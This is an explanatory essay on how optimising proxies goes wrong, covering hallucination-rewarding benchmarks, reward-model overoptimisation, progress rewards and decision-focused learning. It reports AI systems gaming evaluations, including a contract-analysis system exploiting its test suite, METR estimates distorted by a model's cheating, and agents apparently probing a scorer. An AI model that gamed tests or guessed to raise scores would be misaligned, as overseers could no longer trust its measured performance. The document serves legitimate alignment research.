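If wrong answers aren't penalised, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its scoring guide suggests that this response may score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement.

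Scoring models by accuracy alone can rank a less reliable model first. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers nearly all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

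OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5-mini, so accuracy scores don't force developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of current models' guessing results from it.

### What happens when the question states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces false answers. The method asks a model the same question twice, then asks it whether its two answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows how this method affected four models' results on SimpleQA. The wrong-answer figures are each model's accuracy minus its published score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

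| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the method | Wrong with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Every model became less accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only 7 fewer right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, which had the least favourable trade-off, the method is worth using if a wrong answer does at least slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold is lower for the other three models.

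Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, an approach they call an open rubric. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, the models still answered too often. Without the two-answer method, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

With the rule stated, the two-answer method raised scores at every penalty, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, however, Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose by one or two points, which shows that a second answer can help a model guess, but not that an accuracy score can reward abstaining.

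Penalties also face practical objections. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so in ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating how much weight a lift can carry could be dangerous. A benchmark that sorts replies only into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions has no category for a useful reply such as "I would guess 1912, but I'm not sure".

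Penalties for wrong answers also make mistakes in the answer key more harmful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer may fail to match the key because the key leaves out a valid alternative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering. If the key rejects one in ten correct answers, the average falls to −0.12, and the model should abstain even though it would probably be right.

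Developers can also use this kind of scoring in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But if the reward were too large, such as 0.75 points for abstaining, a model that was right 60% of the time and could not tell which answers were right would score highest by never answering.

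### Rewards learned from human choices

An answer key doesn't cover qualities such as clarity or tact. To train for these, developers fit a reward model to a limited number of people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers usually measure the optimisation pressure in this training by how far the model has moved from its reference policy, which is its behaviour before the training. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

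$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before training and *π*(*y*) is its probability afterwards. If training makes each answer the model still gives ten times as likely, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged, sample *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-*n*. Keeping the best of 10 gives a divergence of at most 1.4, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives at most 5.9.

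The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In these experiments a fixed reward model, called the gold model, took the place of human judges. It labelled the data for training the proxy reward models and then scored the results. As training raised the proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

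$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *R* is the gain in gold score, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model's size and training data.

The curve peaks at log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, where its slope is zero. It is fairly flat there, so a developer who trains to twice the divergence at the peak still keeps 92% of the maximum gain. The whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times that divergence. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect even a large overshoot.

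*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that larger language models started out better and gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller models. Both improvement in the gold score and overoptimisation took more divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-*n*. Adding a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score that reinforcement learning reached at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score.

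The same pattern appears when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the curve fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. A correction that discouraged long answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 judged the answers in this study, and a reward model judged them in the earlier one. Both studies therefore compare one automatic judge with another, and unless people agree with the final judge, the results do not show how people's opinions would change.

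### How far can a given amount of preference data go?

The best amount of optimisation depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from a simplified model. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If people make *M* comparisons, the KL divergence is at most *K*, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, then the average gain is at most

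$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limits the gain because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The developer can at most pick the best of these, and the expected quality of the best of many random draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

Suppose *p* is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain is at most 3.3*σ*, and a divergence above 5.3 cannot raise that limit. With a million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit is 4.5*σ*, just over a third higher.

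Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They used up to 300,000 of its comparisons to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Their theory also shows that true quality need not fall. For any allowed divergence, they can choose the comparisons, the starting model and the proxy so that the average gain stays above a level that depends on the data and the divergence in much the same way as the limit. With these choices, further optimisation stops helping but does not wipe out the gain. A developer with an ordinary dataset has no such guarantee, but can reduce the risk of a fall by matching the divergence to the data.

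### Training, selection and prompting

A developer can raise a proxy score by training the model's parameters, selecting among its answers or rewriting its instructions (the prompt). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three methods with a calculation small enough to check by hand. In it, a system has five possible answers, and two proxies are meant to measure how good they are.

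| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before optimisation, the average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A scores the three common answers almost correctly but gives its highest scores to two rare, poor ones. The next table shows the results when the system samples several answers and keeps the one proxy A scores highest.

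| Answers sampled | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| 8 | 0.776 | **0.680** |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 |

With eight samples, the system usually finds answer c, and its true reward more than doubles. With 100 samples, it usually finds d or e, and its true reward is lower than with no selection.

Wahi represents parameter training by multiplying each answer's probability by a number that grows with its proxy score. As optimisation pressure increases, the true reward rises to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 at the highest pressure tested. His stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along a single fixed scale, so it cannot put all the probability on answer e. Its true reward ends at 0.603, just below its peak.

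Prompting is not safer in general. Proxy B's largest error is on answer a, which is worthless but makes up half of the system's output from the start. With this proxy, all three methods make the outcome worse. Keeping whichever of just two samples proxy B scores higher cuts the true reward from 0.309 to 0.179, and prompting eventually lowers it to about 0.042.

Where the proxy's errors lie therefore matters as much as the amount of optimisation. Staying close to the reference policy still gives some protection. If the errors all lie within a range of width *W*, the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward can grow by at most *W* times the square root of half the KL divergence. If *W* is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the increase is at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, the full width of the range, so the bound gives no protection.

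The example has five answers and no language model, so it cannot show how often these failures happen in practice. But Wahi also describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the pass rate on one criterion used by an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's actual task was identifying defects, and its precision at that did not change.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

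A learned reward can also go wrong because people give credit for progress. A person may prefer to see a robot walk towards a door than stand still, although the aim is to get through the door. The reward of a state is how good it is to be there, while its value also includes the rewards that are likely to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly confusing the two can lead a system to the worst possible result.

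Their example has three states. The system starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, where it may have to wait a long time for an opportunity. It then enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay for any length of time or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, and after reaching it the system returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A system that keeps pursuing the goal earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy also gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Pursuing the goal then earns 21 proxy points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The system therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, a proxy made of 93%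 reward and 7% value is enough to make the system stay.

The usual way of learning rewards can produce this confusion because it assumes that people choose between two short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. If people also consider what is likely to happen after each clip, the method attributes the expected future reward to the last state shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward is the value function plus a constant when people compare single steps from the same starting point in this way and there are enough comparisons to link all the states.

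They point to a 2018 experiment in which agents learned to play Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. As a practical case, they imagine an AI therapist treating a patient who washes his hands compulsively. Short periods of resisting the urge are steps towards a cure. A system that earns a reward for each short period, but nothing more after the patient recovers, could keep repeating them and never move on to longer ones.

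Rewarding progress often works well because it lets a system learn before it has reached the goal. Some methods do this without changing which behaviour is best, and Marklund and colleagues cite one from 1999. Their theorem about slightly confusing reward with value covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble where the goal is rewarding but hard to revisit, and where a system can linger in a promising state that is itself unrewarding. They also concede that a reward learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. A company would probably notice a therapist that never cured anyone and correct that fault, but the next intermediate goal might cause the same problem.

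### Programmed checks

For tasks such as programming and mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a program that runs tests on the model's code or compares its answer with a known solution. A programmed check applies the same rule every time, unaffected by people's vague impressions. But it covers only what its writer included. Wahi points out that a test suite checks only some of the requirements in a program's specification. Similarly, passing a format check reveals little about whether an answer's content is right.

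Cheating can raise a score a great deal. Wahi describes a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases in which a system passed all 47 when it exploited the evaluation and 32 (68.1%) in a clean run.

The same problem affects attempts to measure the most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

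The lowest figure is about a day and a half of human work, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the estimate, even though the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success raises the estimate, even though the model has not shown that it can do the task. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. In August 2026 it also reported that, in a separate cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents seemed to act mainly out of an interest in how the scorer worked.

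## Does training directly on the intended outcome work better?

An obvious remedy for a bad proxy is to train the system on the outcome itself. Planning problems allow a fair test because the outcome can be measured. For example, after a van finishes its deliveries, we can calculate how many minutes a better route would have saved. Training the system to minimise those lost minutes leads to better decisions than training it on ordinary prediction error when the prediction model is too simple for the data. When the model is right, or flexible enough to be nearly right, training on prediction error often works as well or better, because it uses more of the information in each example.

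### Predictions, decisions and regret

In a navigation app, a model predicts the travel time on each road from data such as the weather and the time of day, and an optimiser then finds the quickest route for those predicted times. Developers usually train the model on squared error, which doesn't depend on how the optimiser uses the predictions. In decision-focused learning, they instead penalise regret, which here is how much longer the chosen route takes than the route that was actually quickest.

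Suppose two routes take 10 and 11 minutes. The table compares four pairs of predictions. The last column is a surrogate loss, explained below.

| Predicted times | Squared error | Route chosen | Regret | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 | 32 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 10 | 2 | Second | 1 | 3 |
| 10.4 and 10.6 | 0.32 | First | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 and 20 | 81 | First | 0 | 0 |

The predictions of 14 and 15 are both 4 minutes too high, but they rank the routes correctly, so the driver still takes the faster one. The predictions of 11 and 10 have a much smaller squared error, but they reverse the order, so the driver takes the slower route and spends an extra minute on the road.

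Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, turned this regret into a loss for any problem in which the total cost is a weighted sum:

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^{*}(\hat c) - c^\top w^{*}(c)$$

Here *c* lists the true costs and *ĉ* the predicted ones. A decision *w* lists how much of each item to use, so its total cost is *c*ᵀ*w*. The decision with the lowest total cost when the costs are *c* is *w\**(*c*). For predictions of 11 and 10, the first term is 11 and the second is 10.

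Accurate predictions still guarantee good decisions. A bound in Liu's (2026) tutorial on the field, *Decision-Focused Learning*, implies that the regret in the two-route problem is never more than the sum of the two prediction errors. But good decisions don't require accurate predictions, since doubling every predicted time leaves every decision unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this by fitting straight lines to 20 data points for two roads whose costs follow curves. The lines with the lowest squared error fit the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so they often lead to the wrong choice of road. The lines with the lowest regret fit the data very poorly but lead to the right choice every time.

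### Why a proxy returns

Gradient descent can't minimise this regret directly. If the predictions are 11 and 10, raising the second to 10.1 doesn't change the route, so the regret stays at 1 and its slope is zero. The regret changes only when the order of the predictions changes, and then it drops straight to zero. In larger problems too, each candidate decision is best for a whole region of predicted costs, so the regret is constant inside each region and jumps at the borders. The error count used in classification has the same flaw, and Elmachtoub and Grigas show that it is a special case of their loss.

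They therefore train on a surrogate, which they call SPO+:

$$\ell_{+}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w}\{c^\top w - 2\hat c^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^{*}(c) - c^\top w^{*}(c)$$

They reach it in three steps, none of which can lower the loss:

1. They write the regret as a maximum over the decisions that look best under the predicted costs, then extend the maximum to all feasible decisions. The formula contains a multiplier on the predicted costs, and with the right multiplier this step changes nothing.
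2. They set the multiplier to 2 in every case.
3. They replace the lowest predicted cost of any decision with the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best, which makes the loss convex.

For predictions of 11 and 10, the loss is still 1 after the second step, which equals the regret, and rises to 3 after the third step.

With two routes, the surrogate is max(0, *D* − 2*g*), where *D* is how much longer the slower route really takes and *g* is how much longer the model predicts it will take. This is a form of hinge loss, and it reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true one. When the predictions are 11 and 10, gradient descent on this loss lowers the first and raises the second, which is what the driver needs.

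But the surrogate can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the second route is usually 1 minute faster but is 10 minutes slower one day in five, when a bridge opens, and the app has no information about the bridge. On average the second route is 1.2 minutes slower, so the app should always choose the first. However, the average surrogate loss is lowest when the app predicts that the second route is half a minute faster, so the app sends every driver on the second route. A model trained on squared error would predict the average gap of 1.2 minutes and choose the first route.

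Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising their surrogate also minimises regret if the prediction model is unrestricted and the costs can take any value, vary symmetrically around their average, and have a single best decision at that average. The bridge makes the costs asymmetric. Squared error doesn't need symmetry, because predicting the average always minimises it. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) adds bounds on how much regret can remain when training stops short of the surrogate's minimum, similar to those for classification.

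Other methods also avoid the flat regions. When the best decision changes smoothly with the predictions, developers can calculate a gradient through the optimiser itself, as Donti and colleagues did in 2017 for problems with quadratic costs. Liu also describes networks that predict the decision directly and networks that approximate a slow optimiser during training. The approximation saves computing time, but its errors become part of the training objective.

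### When the prediction model is too simple

Decision-focused learning helps most when no choice of parameters lets the model fit the data everywhere. Liu gives an example with two routes. One always has a cost of 1, and the cost of the other depends on a single measurement, such as the weather. A driver should switch routes when the measurement is about 1. If the driver predicts the second route's cost using the straight line with the lowest squared error, the switch happens at 4, because that line also has to fit many cases far from the switch, where the choice is obvious. A line with a higher squared error can put the switch in the right place.

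Elmachtoub and Grigas tested their surrogate on simulated journeys across a grid with 40 roads. Each road's cost depended on five measurements through a polynomial of degree 1 to 8. They trained linear models with the surrogate, squared error and absolute error, so a higher degree made these models a worse approximation of the costs. They also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves. They ran 50 simulations for each setting and tested each model on 10,000 new cases.

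With degrees 1 and 2, the three linear methods did about equally well, though squared error did slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, the surrogate generally did best. But with 5,000 training examples, the random forests did about as well as the surrogate, even though their training took no account of the decision. A similar experiment on choosing among 50 investments gave the same pattern, except that the surrogate's advantage appeared at a higher degree.

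More recent methods are designed to give better gradients. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) removes the part of the prediction error that has no effect on the decision. For example, an error that adds 4 minutes to both routes can't change the choice between them. The method achieved lower regret than its competitors in most tests, which included simulated linear problems and one task with real data.

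### When estimating first works better

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) found in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that training on regret can be the slower way to learn. In their simplest example, a decision-maker accepts or rejects cases whose average cost rises along a straight line of known slope, and the only unknown is where the line crosses zero.

If the decision-maker estimates the line by least squares and then decides, the average regret after *n* cases is 1/(2*n*), or 0.005 after 100 cases and 0.0005 after 1,000. Hu and colleagues simulated the alternative of picking the crossing point that would have given the lowest total cost on past cases. With that method, ten times as much data cut the regret by a factor of only about 4.7.

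The reason is easiest to see without noise. A single case then fixes the line exactly, so the estimated line gives no regret. Training on regret, however, uses only which side of zero each past decision should have fallen on, so it can narrow the crossing point only to the gap between two neighbouring cases.

Hu and colleagues prove a more general version for linear costs, mainly assuming that the model can represent the true average costs. The size of estimation's advantage depends on how rare near-ties between decisions are. When the chance of a near-tie shrinks in proportion to the gap between the best two decisions, the bounds on regret fall roughly as 1/*n* for estimation and 1/*n*^(2/3) for training on regret. If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, both bounds fall only as about 1/√*n*.

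They also tested imperfect models on a road grid. A linear model that was too simple did better with the surrogate than with squared error, although its regret could still be high. A flexible model trained on squared error did much better, almost matching a model with exactly the right form. Its regret was higher when they trained it on the surrogate instead. A team with enough data might therefore gain more from a better model than from a better loss.

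Estimating first has practical advantages too. A team can use any prediction method, people can check whether the predicted costs are sensible, and the predictions remain useful if the feasible set changes, for example because a road closes. Hu and colleagues still prefer direct training in some cases, such as when the model must be a shallow decision tree that people can understand, because a model that simple is almost certain to be wrong.

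### A bakery's order

The comparison also holds for many problems in which costs aren't weighted sums. Suppose a bakery pays 1 for each loaf it stocks, loses 4 for each customer it turns away, and throws out what is left. The cheapest policy is to order enough to cover demand on 75% of days, so predicting average demand is not enough.

The bakery assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, in which quiet days are the most common and a few are very busy. It can estimate the mean by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the mean that makes the recorded demand most probable. It then orders 1.39 times that mean. Or it can use integrated training, which picks the mean for which ordering 1.39 times as much would have cost the least over the recorded days. The table gives the approximate average regret per day.

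| True demand | Days of data | Estimate first | Integrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean of 50 | 100 | **0.48** | 0.75 |
| Exponential, mean of 50 | 1,000 | **0.05** | 0.08 |
| Equally likely from 0 to 100 | 100 | 0.97 | **0.38** |
| Equally likely from 0 to 100 | 1,000 | 0.68 | **0.04** |

If the assumption is right, every recorded day helps to estimate the mean, and estimating first has about a third less regret. If the assumption is wrong, the bakery that estimates first settles on 69 loaves instead of 75, however much data it collects.

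Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues prove this pattern for a broad class of smooth problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023). If the model is correct and there is plenty of data, estimating first is better, in the sense that its chance of exceeding any given level of regret is no higher than with integrated training. If the model is wrong, integrated training is better in the same sense.

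Real models are rarely exactly right, so the useful question is how wrong a model can be before integrated training wins. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that estimating first can still make large regrets less likely when the model is only nearly right. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the model's error with the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√*n*:

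- **Model error much smaller than the noise:** estimating first has the lowest regret.
- **Model error much larger than the noise:** integrated training beats estimating first, and choosing the decision with the lowest average cost on past data, without a model, beats both.
- **The two about equal:** estimating first has the least random variation but the largest systematic error, so either method can win.

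More data therefore favours integrated training, because the noise shrinks while the model's error stays. The kind of error matters as well as its size. A bakery's model could get the shape of demand on quiet days wrong and still lead the bakery to order the right number of loaves.

### A battery on the Indian power market

Training on regret can also leave a forecast poorly suited to any further processing. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) studies batteries that buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Their profit depends on the differences between prices, so training on regret does little to keep the forecast's overall level accurate.

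Suppose the true prices are 40 and 90, the market caps prices at 100, and a model forecasts 90 and 140. The forecast gap of 50 is correct. If the operator cuts the forecasts to 90 and 100 to respect the cap, the squared error falls from 5,000 to 2,600, but the forecast gap shrinks to 10. If battery wear costs 20 per cycle, the operator would then leave the battery idle and miss a profit of 30.

The paper recommends that developers anchor the level of the forecast before using it and compare their systems with strong statistical forecasts. On the Indian day-ahead market, a plain average of three such forecasts beat every decision-focused variant in the final test.

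### Regret still needs a cost function

Decision-focused learning removes one gap between training and use, but someone still has to choose how to score decisions. If hospitals had trained their software to minimise regret measured in medical spending, it would still have favoured the wrong patients.

Averaging the regret is also a choice. Suppose one navigation model loses a minute on each of ten trips, while another loses nothing on nine and eight minutes on the tenth. The second has the lower average regret, 0.8 minutes against 1, but an ambulance service might prefer the first. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains models to minimise the average of the largest regrets rather than of all regrets. If only the worst tenth of trips counts, the first model's average regret is 1 minute and the second's is 8.

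### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Sometimes the true outcome is available but gives the system little to learn from. An agent that can earn a reward only at the end of a long game may play thousands of times without earning one. Rewarding progress can help, but it can also lead the agent to stay at an intermediate step, as happened with the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A method from 1999, called potential-based reward shaping, avoids this by rewarding changes in progress. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from *s* to *s'*, its reward *r* becomes

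$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted rewards, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first one is left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change its starting state *s*₀, so every way of behaving loses the same amount and the best one stays the best.

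For example, let *γ* be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 at the top of the ladder and 0 everywhere else. The agent gains 4.5 when it reaches the top. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. If it stays for ever, it loses 0.5 at every step, and those losses also add up to 4.5 after discounting. Either way, its net gain from the ladder is zero.

The best potential is each state's value to an ideal player. An agent could then play perfectly by looking one step ahead, because the expected shaped reward would be zero for the best move and negative for any other. Designers don't know these values in advance, but a rough guess can speed up learning. A bad guess can slow it down, and although the formula keeps the best behaviour the same, it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. If the game can end, the potential must be zero at the end, or an agent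 could keep the bonus by finishing on the ladder.

### Imitating successful attempts

Another common method is to collect many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the system to imitate them. Developers use it on language models, for instance by keeping the correct answers. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate, but the improvement may be tiny. If a system chooses two actions equally often, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

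Many tasks have scores instead of clear successes, so developers often count an attempt as a success if its score passes a threshold. This is a proxy, but a system can learn faster from it than from the true score. Suppose a system is equally likely to choose a steady action that always scores 0.55 or a risky one that scores 1 on 45% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The steady action's average score is only 0.1 higher, but with a threshold of 0.5 its success rate is 55 percentage points higher, so the system can learn to prefer it faster. To stay faithful to the true score, a developer could instead label each attempt a success with a probability equal to its score.

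| What counts as a success | Steady action chosen afterwards | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.500 |
| Random label, faithful to the score | 55% | 0.505 |
| Score above 0.5 | 69% | **0.519** |
| Score above 0.9 | 0% | 0.450 |

The threshold of 0.5 improves the system nearly four times as much as the faithful label does, but the threshold of 0.9 makes the system worse than before, because only the risky action can pass it.

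Russo gives a formula that separates the two effects. For a single choice like this one,

$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\;\times\;\text{correlation}$$

*I* measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. It is the square of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, and *Ĩ* is the same quantity for the proxy. The correlation is between the actions' true success rates and their success rates under the proxy. With the threshold of 0.5, the first factor is 3.8 and the correlation is 1. With 0.9, the first factor rises to 10 but the correlation is −1, so the stronger signal makes the system learn more quickly to prefer actions with lower true success rates.

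Russo finds a similar pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. One action reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with most of their scores near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds do much better than the faithful label, but very high ones favour the volatile actions and lower the average score. The formula assumes exact imitation, so it doesn't account for mistakes a network makes when it learns from a limited number of attempts.

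A developer can try several thresholds and keep the one with the best average score on fresh attempts. Elmachtoub and Grigas chose between versions of a model in a similar way on their road grid, training each version on its own loss and keeping the one with the lowest regret on separate data. A flat or noisy measure of the outcome may be a poor training loss, but a developer can still use it to choose the best trained system.

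## What can be done when the outcome cannot be written as a cost?

Often nobody can write the intended outcome as a cost, and the developer has only a proxy and some idea of how far to trust it. Researchers have proposed limiting how hard the system optimises the proxy, keeping its behaviour close to familiar behaviour, treating the proxy as evidence of what its author meant, and changing the proxy along the way. All of these methods need some information about the outcome, such as how wrong the proxy can be or how much harm ordinary behaviour does.

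### Stopping before the proxy fails

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop training on a proxy reward. It describes a policy, a system's rule for choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The proxy and the true reward each define a direction in which the frequencies could move, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

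If the angle is below 90 degrees, training on the proxy normally raises both rewards at first. This can change when training reaches a limit, for example when the system already takes an action every time and cannot take it more often. Training then has to change direction to follow the limit, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the developer believes the angle is at most *θ*. The rule is to stop as soon as

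$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{(largest possible gain per unit of distance)}$$

If the directions of the proxy and true rewards differ by at most *θ*, a step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction is at most *φ* + *θ* away from the true one. The true reward can therefore fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. With a *θ* of 30 degrees, training stops when a step increases the proxy reward by less than half as much as an unobstructed step of the same length would. If the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks during training, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the path.

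The same geometry applies to the machine that maximises happiness when people value happiness plus beauty. The angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. Starting from 3 units of each, the machine raises happiness to 3.58 before it runs out of spare resources. After that, each extra unit of happiness uses up 1.5 units of beauty, and the proxy gain per unit of distance drops to 0.55. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops the machine when happiness reaches 3.58, where the total of 6.58 is the highest on its path.

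If a developer wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the total would fall to 6.29. If they wrongly believed it was at most 5 degrees, it would fall to 4.89, below the starting total of 6. Too much caution also loses value. If people in fact cared only about happiness, stopping at 3.58 would give up about a sixth of the 4.25 they could have had.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly generated rewards. Heavy optimisation lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented all of these falls when the bound on the angle was correct. But it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and the losses were smaller when the angle was small.

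A developer could estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Calculating how often a large system takes each action also takes a lot of computation, and the resulting estimates are noisy.

### Sampling from the better part of ordinary behaviour

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". Its motivating example is a system told to make money on the stock market, whose objective does not penalise causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as the strategies human traders use, and ranks them by the proxy, which here is the money made. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely each action ordinarily is.

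No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *D*(*a*) is the ordinary probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser and *c*(*a*) the harm it does, which cannot be negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With *q* = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times its ordinary level. The developer only needs to know that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

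Wahi's example of five answers shows how the choice of *q* matters. In it, proxy A gives its highest score to e, a rare and poor answer.

| Fraction *q* | Harm at most | Answer e's share of output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary level | 0.5% | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1% | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 2.5% | **0.793** |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 5% | 0.685 |
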